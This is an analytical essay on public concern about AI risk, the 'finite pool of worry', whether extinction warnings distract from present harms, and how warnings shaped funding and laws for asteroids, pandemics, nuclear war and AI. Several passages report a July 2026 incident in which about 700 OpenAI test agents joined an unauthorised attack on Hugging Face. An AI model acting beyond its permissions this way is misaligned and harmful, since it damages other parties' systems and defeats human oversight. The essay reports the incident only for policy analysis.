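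People worry about AI for many reasons besides extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of it, a share that has held steady. Their foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

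Several governments have passed laws about AI despite the issue's low salience. But when few voters care strongly about an issue, officials and lobbyists have more freedom to decide what the laws contain.

The 2020 pandemic shows how quickly public concern about a risk can change. Scientists had warned about pandemics for decades without making them a leading issue for voters. In April 2020 almost half of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. Three years later hardly anyone did, although another pandemic was still possible.

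No event has done the same for AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues found a small example in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement on extinction came out in May 2023, though they remained very low, and the first international summit on AI safety that November hardly affected them. Few people searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when news spread of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" both rose sharply that month. A search may reflect only brief curiosity, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a rough guide to salience.

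In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents acted without permission, which makes the attack a much more concrete example of lost control than anything the public had heard about in 2023. Pew's 2025 poll, the Seismic survey and the experiment by Hou and colleagues all ended before the attack, so their results don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The Raine case suggests that news of a real event can have more effect than a warning. But few people will connect a break-in to a company's computers with their own families, so I expect the attack increased concern about losing control more than it increased salience.

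Pollsters could check by repeating the questions from before the attack word for word. They would need large samples to detect a change in salience. If 10 of 1,000 people polled in June named AI as the most important problem and 20 of 1,000 did in September, the doubling could still be due to chance.

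## Does worry about one risk reduce worry about another?

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear takes some worry away from an old one. She used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Early studies gave it some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites a study of farmers in Argentina in which greater worry about the climate went with less worry about politics. Other studies found that the 2008 recession seemed to make people in Britain and the United States less concerned about climate change.

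The finite pool of attention is a more modest idea, in which a new worry draws people's attention away from their other worries without making those worries weaker. A mother whose child is in hospital may not think about her mortgage for a week, but if someone asks her about it, she is as worried as ever. If public worry works like this, a government that wants support for pandemic defences during a scare about AI only has to remind people of pandemics. If worry about AI actually reduces worry about pandemics, a reminder won't be enough.

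### The pandemic as a natural experiment

COVID-19 let researchers study whether fear of one threat reduces fear of others, because in early 2020 it caused widespread fear that they could not have created in an experiment. The virus arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's opinions about other threats. Most of the studies look at climate change, partly because researchers had already been asking people about it.

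*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was hardly changed. On the fourth, people rated it 0.10 points less serious for themselves and their families on a five-point scale. They also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK's future, almost equal shares chose each.

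However, the surveys were fourteen months apart, and the first ended a few days before Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, blocked roads across central London. Concern could have risen during 2019 and then fallen when the virus arrived, and the surveys would have missed both changes. Evensen and colleagues consider this but doubt it, because the pandemic affected people's lives far more than the protests did. Another limitation is that respondents judged how serious climate change was, and people can still think a problem is serious after they stop worrying about it.

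Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, asked a representative panel of 7,998 Norwegians how worried they were. Between January 2020 and January 2021, worry about climate change fell slightly, mostly among people born before 1980. If fear of the virus had caused the fall, the people most afraid of it should have shown the largest drop. But the change did not correlate with how much people worried that they or their family would be infected. Worry about jobs or the economy might still have played a part.

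Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, compared attention with worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Worry about one tended to go with worry about the other, only partly because people thought the two were connected. Weber co-wrote the paper, which found limited evidence for her own hypothesis.

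Attention to climate change fell sharply early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted the links that Americans shared on Facebook. Before late March 2020, about 0.25% of the links shared on a typical day mentioned climate change or global warming. Over the next four and a half months, 0.05% did. The number of climate links also fell, so their share shrank not only because people were posting more about the virus. Climate links briefly recovered during that autumn's record wildfires, most of all in the western states, where many of the fires were.

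### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, think worry about climate change also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. They analysed nearly 19 million tweets on the subject. According to the university's summary, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), the number of these tweets per year fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and the tweets expressed less fear and anger. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for news coverage and natural disasters.

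Dunaief reports in *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* that there were an estimated 40.5 fewer climate tweets a day for every thousand new American COVID-19 cases. On a day with 200,000 new cases, as in the winter of 2020–21, that would mean about 8,100 fewer tweets, compared with an average of roughly 22,000 a day in 2019. A follow-up study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), again found less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

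Surveys and tweets may disagree because they measure different things. Asking people about climate change brings it to mind, whereas nobody prompts them to tweet. Surveys can therefore miss a loss of attention, while a drop in tweets can be mistaken for a loss of worry. Spisak and colleagues also note that people may tell a pollster they are concerned because it sounds responsible, while doing very little about it. That would make concern look steadier in surveys than it really is.

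The tone of the tweets is better evidence for Smirnov's view, but it can change even if nobody's worry does. Suppose 100 people tweet about the climate, 40 of them angrily. When the virus arrives, 30 of the angry ones and ten of the others switch to tweeting about lockdowns. The angry share of climate tweets falls from 40% to 17%, even if everyone is as worried about the climate as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, as the British and Norwegian surveys did. Those surveys found at most a small drop in worry, so the evidence for a finite pool of attention is much stronger than the evidence for a finite pool of worry.

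Evidence from the war in Ukraine is similar. The conference paper *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* reports that fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 European Union countries between January and autumn 2022. Europe had just had its hottest summer on record, which may explain the rise.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek used an autumn 2023 survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine. About 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were very or fairly worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who said it had affected them least. Living through one disaster may make others easier to imagine, but the gap could also arise because some people choose the top of every scale. A single survey can't show whether the war changed anyone's mind.

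### Support for costly policies

People may stay worried and still become less willing to pay. In April 2022, political scientists asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries whether they supported taxes on fossil fuels. About 28% did when climate change wasn't mentioned. Support was about 40% among people who had just read a sentence about the climate crisis, but only about 30% if that sentence also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. Mentioning a second crisis removed most of the increase.

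In *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos found, by contrast, that the war's economic effects did not make people less willing to support climate action. Their experiment included 5,438 Germans in 2022. The two experiments asked about different things, and it is especially hard to win support for a fuel tax when energy prices are soaring.

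People can also give a risk lower priority without worrying about it less. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, notes that by 2024 climate change had dropped to fourth among Europeans' priorities, behind worries such as economic security and international conflict. It adds that their underlying attitudes to climate change may not have changed much.

### The distraction hypothesis at its strongest

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Their best argument is about institutions, and it doesn't depend on people having a finite pool of worry.

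A legislature may pass only one major law on AI in several years. If its members think the main danger is a future machine that escapes human control, they will invite the people building such machines to explain it to them. They may then write rules for systems that don't exist yet, which cost companies little today. Such a law wouldn't help people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, or whose faces appear in fake pornography, and they would have to wait until the legislature returns to the subject. This could happen even if voters were as worried about these harms as ever. Extinction also has an advantage when legislators set priorities, because almost every other harm looks small beside it, even if its probability is a guess.

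Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made a version of this argument in 2023, warning that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones draws money and lawmakers' attention away from the existing ones. The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised is part of the same campaign.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the argument into four claims about talk of extinction: that it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The paper finds little evidence for any of these claims. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing risks down, so money and power probably explain the prominence of AI executives better than warnings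 do. Companies also have to respond to embarrassing failures of their current systems. In February 2024, for example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from a system's training data may do nothing to keep the system under control. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Critics could also reply that nobody has looked very hard for the effects they describe.

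### Testing it with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results.

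Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to three main groups, which read about catastrophic risks, present harms, or AI's benefits. Each participant in these groups read five headlines with short introductions. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

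Participants then rated various outcomes that AI might cause. In the February study, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that "capability" might mix likelihood and impact, so in the May study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the June study, 4,800 Americans rated all three.

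The table shows the average effect of the catastrophe headlines on people's ratings. The P value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses. Without an adjustment, about three of those would pass the usual 0.05 threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
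|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less certain on the ten-point scale that the June study also used. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing present harms, and in February they made people think it more capable of causing them. In June, all the groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

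The May result for impact casts some doubt on the claim in the paper's title. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction hypothesis predicts this, since a harm such as biased hiring software may seem trivial next to a catastrophe. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is hardly weaker than it would be at 0.049.

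The larger June study did not replicate the effect. Its margin of error ran from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely, at least among the Americans it tested. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. But the studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, and every May participant rated one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. Another replication in Britain would help.

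The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. On average, people rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about as high as that of present harms or benefits. Many of them may not have rated all the outcomes on the same scale.

The experiments also compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. Outside an experiment, a story about extinction may replace a story about biased software, so its readers never learn about the software. Even a perfect experiment on individuals, with many more than five headlines, could not show whether a committee cancelled a hearing on facial recognition or a foundation turned down a grant.

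### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance looked for such effects outside the laboratory. Warnings about extinction had suddenly become prominent that spring. He reasoned that if they drew attention away from present harms, people and organisations working on those harms should have lost some of their audience or money.

He found little sign that warnings about extinction from AI had drawn attention away from its present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the warnings than before. Several critics of extinction talk, including Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 made in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised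 more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

This evidence is weak, as he acknowledged. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, so work on present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings. He tried to adjust for this with a simple statistical model, in which most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, but he doubted the model's assumptions. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so grants made in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. He also disclosed that he worked closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

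*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies heavily on his analysis, so the two are not independent. It does add later evidence from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. That fits poorly with the claim that concern about extinction had taken over lawmakers' agenda, though it is only one state in one year.

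Later evidence also comes from news articles collected by Allaham and colleagues, in which existential risk ranked fifth among six kinds of harm, ahead only of environmental damage. But the ranking covers January 2022 to October 2024 as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether coverage of any particular harm shrank when the warnings began.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 analysis of grants and followers with several more years of data. A repeat would be useful because 2023 was an unusually easy year for everyone working on AI to attract support. Two causes can both gain support while interest in their subject is growing quickly, but they are more likely to compete once the growth stops.

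### When time is fixed

A person can worry about many dangers at once, but a committee that has time for 40 hearings a year can't hold 41.

Suppose a committee held two hearings on AI last year, both about biased hiring software. After a wave of warnings about extinction, it holds eight, five about extinction and three about present harms. Present harms have gained a hearing, although critics could truthfully say that their share of the AI hearings has fallen from all to less than half. The six extra hearings replaced hearings on other subjects, such as railways. If the committee had instead kept to two AI hearings and given one to extinction, present harms would have lost half their time. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure the hours spent on present harms as well as their share of the AI hearings.

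Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 also had a fixed timetable. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The researcher behind the 2023 analysis counted this as some evidence for the distraction hypothesis. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes get enough of ministers' time.

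Large institutions can avoid some of the trade-off by dividing work among specialists. The European Union adopted its climate law, which requires a 55% cut in net emissions by 2030 compared with 1990, in June 2021, because officials had kept working on it while the public was focused on the pandemic. Attention is scarcer among the few leaders who decide which bills get a vote, and in small bodies where two or three people handle everything to do with AI.

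Newsrooms have similar limits. A newspaper can publish any number of articles online, but it may have only one reporter who understands AI. As Allaham and colleagues point out, journalists helped to expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly using an algorithm. Investigations like that take months. If the reporter spends those months covering warnings about extinction, her readers may never learn about a similar scandal.

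## Have public warnings changed budgets and laws?

A legislature can't deal with everything at once, so it needs a reason to take up a subject this year instead of next. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three conditions that usually have to be met together: officials see a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the political mood favours it. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, and people who have pressed the same proposal for years may suddenly get it passed, though the window can close within months.

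Warnings and statistics are rarely enough to open a policy window. Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", thought that problems "need a little push", often from a crisis or disaster. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's stricter definition, in which the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and must harm a particular place or group or reveal a possible harm to it. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at about the same time.

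Some widely publicized events are followed by new laws, but many change nothing. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. School shootings also get a great deal of attention, but they seldom lead to new laws, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

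A warning that nobody acts on may therefore still matter, if it leads someone to prepare the bill that a later disaster makes possible.

### The search for asteroids

In the 1980s many scientists came to believe that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and some began to ask whether other objects might hit Earth. Congress asked NASA for a study in 1990. Two years later a group of astronomers proposed a network of telescopes to search for dangerous objects, but the network was never funded.

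In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. According to *NASA’s NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, the collision gave significant impetus to the search programme that followed. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of the nearby objects at least a kilometre wide, any of which could cause a global catastrophe. NASA reached the goal late, at the end of 2010, but it had been spending only $3 million to $5 million a year on the search.

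In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) found that for the next five years NASA spent less on the search than its headquarters staff spent on travel. By January 2019 astronomers had found only about 40% of these objects.

NASA's search for asteroids got more money when the agency wanted them for something other than preventing impacts. In 2010 the Obama administration dropped a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and began to consider sending them to an asteroid, so NASA had to find a suitable one. Its budget request for the search rose from $3.8 million to about $20 million. The request then doubled for 2014, when NASA proposed to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon.

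Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the second increase when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The explosion, which injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, would otherwise be a more obvious explanation for the increase.

The next large increase paid for DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change the asteroid's path. Congress started funding DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks Congress probably did this because a laboratory in Maryland would run the mission and had no other planetary spacecraft to build. By 2019 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence, 40 times as much as in 2009.

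Dreier infers these motives from the timing and wording of budget documents, and NASA may have mentioned astronauts only because it expected that to appeal to Congress. The National Research Council had also published an influential report in early 2010 on what a bigger search could achieve. Still, asteroids were as dangerous in 2005 as in 2010, so the danger alone can't explain why the funding came when it did.

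The earlier warnings also mattered to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to meet the 2005 goal. It repeatedly lost competitions for science missions and went ahead only after planetary defence had its own line in NASA's budget, where an official duty to find asteroids counted for more than scientific interest.

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by almost a third, to $1.9 billion, while giving planetary defence $304 million, slightly more than before. Astronomers had briefly given the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) considered whether the scare would help planetary defence. The scare may have helped, but most of the money was for NEO Surveyor, which NASA was already building.

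Congress then gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than NASA had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million for 2027 (AGU, 2026), but The Planetary Society expected the final decision to wait for the new Congress (*The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, 2026). NASA plans for planetary defence spending to fall to about $81 million in 2028, after the telescope's launch, which would still be about 20 times what it spent before 2010.

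### Nuclear war on television

About 100 million Americans watched the film *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with affecting public opinion, but studies of its audience found less effect than people had expected. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on defence policy or President Reagan. Other researchers found that some viewers thought about nuclear war more often afterwards.

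The film may have come too late to change many minds. The year before, as many as a million people had gathered in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and polls found that about three-quarters of Americans favoured one.

The film affected President Reagan, but how much it changed his policy is hard to tell. He saw it in October, before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that America needed a deterrent. He had talked of abolishing nuclear weapons before he saw the film, and that autumn he also sat through a briefing on the country's plan for nuclear war. Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, but the treaty depended at least as much on Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

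The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads now, down from about 70,000 in 1986. These cuts have lasted better than the treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

A less famous warning probably had a clearer effect on spending. In autumn 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Harvard researchers warned that it could lose control of its weapons. One of them, Ashton Carter, briefed a group of senators that November. Congress had just abandoned a proposal to help the Soviets, but within weeks it approved $400 million to secure and destroy their weapons. The programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Congress still funds its successor, although Russia stopped taking part in most of it more than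 a decade ago.

The failed Soviet coup that August was a focusing event, so the warning was not the only cause. The researchers reached a few senators rather than 100 million viewers, but they gave those senators a specific account of the danger and something Congress could pay for.

Private money for preventing nuclear war has been less reliable. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had funded the field since the 1980s and in some years supplied close to half of the field's philanthropic money, but in 2021 it announced that it would leave. It had recently concentrated on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminating existing stocks, and outside evaluators saw no clear way to achieve this. The foundation did not reverse its decision after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

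MacArthur's reasoning makes sense for a charity that wants to know whether its grants work, but a funder who demands visible progress will tend to leave any field where success is invisible. Other donors did not fully replace MacArthur's money, and philanthropic spending on nuclear risks has since been roughly $30 million to $50 million a year.

### Pandemic money comes and goes

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his staff that the country needed a plan. Bird flu was killing people in Asia, and in August Hurricane Katrina showed how badly a government could handle a disaster. In November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Congress provided about $6.1 billion by the following summer, much of it for vaccine production and stockpiles of antiviral drugs.

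This is one of the better examples of a warning leading to funding before a catastrophe. But Congress provided it as emergency spending, which doesn't automatically continue the next year.

Funding also rose and then fell after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, which killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in West Africa. Congress approved $5.4 billion that December. Some of this helped poorer countries detect outbreaks, but only for about five years. When Zika began to spread in 2016 and Congress delayed paying for a response, the Obama administration redirected more than $500 million of the remaining Ebola money. In early 2018 the CDC prepared to reduce its outbreak work from 49 countries to ten, although Congress later replaced part of the funding.

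In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 million to 80 million people. It criticized governments for repeatedly panicking about outbreaks and then neglecting preparedness. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

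DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It spread over weeks rather than striking suddenly, it affected the whole world, and health officials knew about it before the public did. It still had a large effect on Congress, which passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion economic relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the damage and did little to prevent another pandemic. They were writing during the pandemic, when legislators had good reason to put relief first.

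In September 2021, the Biden administration published a prevention plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. A White House adviser compared it to the Apollo programme. The administration hoped to pay for the first part through a large social-spending bill, but the bill failed in the Senate. In 2022 it asked for more, $88 billion over five years, and Congress didn't provide that either. By then more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, and the opportunity to fund prevention had apparently passed.

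Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. In 2025 the Trump administration left it essentially without staff, although the law establishing it remained.

Programmes that already existed did much better. Congress raised funding for the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds emergency medical supplies, from $705 million in 2020 to $980 million in 2024. Over the same period, it raised the budget of BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, from about $560 million to just over $1 billion. These increases are tiny compared with the 2021 plan, but they came through the ordinary budget and outlasted the emergency.

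International pandemic funding has also fallen short of plans. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Donors promised the new Pandemic Fund about $2 billion in its first phase, spread over several years. In May 2025 countries adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States had already withdrawn from the talks.

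### AI before and after the July attack

Governments responded to warnings about AI before anything like a disaster had happened. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company paused. In April Britain promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The statement on extinction followed in May, and in June Britain announced a summit, held at Bletchley Park in November. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute.

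Because of ChatGPT, governments would have taken up AI that year even without the warnings. But they would probably have focused on jobs, privacy and economic growth, and would have had less reason to create institutes that test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was probably more than any company had used by then. Biden, like Reagan, may have been influenced by a film. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

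Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute survived a change of government and became the AI Security Institute.

The 10²⁶ threshold also survived in a California law of September 2025, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that December. California's law grew out of the bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before. A Utah bill also used the threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

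Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, replacing a law that mainly concerned discrimination with one based on giving people notice. A privacy group complained that the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

These laws all predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it can't explain them. Work in Congress had also begun by then. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that a safety group already considered too weak. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act later that month. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require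 incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

After July it becomes harder to separate the effects of warnings from those of events, because employees of AI companies issued a warning letter that same month and an election was approaching. The content of the new proposals gives some clues. Crowell & Moring list several bills that deal specifically with agents breaking into computers, including two that would make developers or operators liable for hacking. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause on building superhuman AI, which looks more like the warnings of 2023.

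The attack also seems to have influenced the agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They also aim to hire an outside auditor by then and to hold the first board reviews by the end of January 2027.

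The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The executive order that Trump signed the same day mainly told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no obligations on companies. The firm's lawyers add that voluntary commitments can still shape what courts and regulators consider reasonable conduct.

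Senate negotiators wanted something stronger, and Stan (2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state laws in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But a few days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, and Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that state and industry representatives were still arguing over whether Congress should override state laws.

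Five months isn't long enough to call the attack a failed focusing event, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. The political mood has also changed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That suggests much higher salience than the 2025 surveys did, but the poll prompted voters with the topic instead of letting them name it, and it combined AI with data centres. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, since they also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

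House members have since formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. Congress will therefore have a bill to consider if a worse incident occurs.

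### What each risk gets now

Most of the AI measures cost governments little, because companies pay to comply with them. A government's budget is therefore a poor guide to how seriously it takes AI. It is a better guide for asteroids and pandemics, where prevention mostly means buying things.

| Risk | Who pays | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | US government | $304 million requested for 2026 | NASA's planetary defence, mainly one telescope |
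| Pandemics and biological attacks | US government | About $2.8 billion in 2024 | The stockpile, BARDA, and a fund that buys drugs and vaccines against attacks |
| Pandemics and biological attacks | Coefficient Giving | More than $200 million over about ten years | Grants, many of them aimed at the worst pandemics |
| AI | US government | $55 million for 2026 | Standards and safety research at one agency |
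| AI | British government | About £66 million a year | The AI Security Institute |
| AI | Philanthropists | Somewhat over $100 million in 2024 | Rough estimate of grants for AI safety |
| Nuclear war | Philanthropists | $30 million to $50 million a year | Rough estimate of grants on nuclear policy and security |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. The American biological figure leaves out most medical research and all state and hospital spending, and it includes products that would be useless in most pandemics. The American AI figure comes from Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants, and covers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that goes well beyond catastrophic risks. The table also leaves out spending on safety research inside AI companies. That spending may well exceed all the public and charitable money, but the companies don't publish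 comparable accounts.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of both AI safety and work on the worst pandemics. Depending on one donor is risky, as MacArthur's departure from the nuclear field showed. More money for AI may be coming. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI, though it didn't say how much would go to each or by when. The same month, ten foundations, led by MacArthur and one other, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people, mostly through work on subjects such as democracy, education and jobs.

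### What makes funding last?

A recent disaster is a good predictor of how much money a government will approve at first, but a much worse predictor of how long the funding will last. Ebola and COVID-19 produced emergency spending that ran out, while the comet's collision with Jupiter was followed by a programme that cost a few million dollars a year. American biodefence spending after 2001 did last, but much of it went to agencies that then had a reason to defend it.

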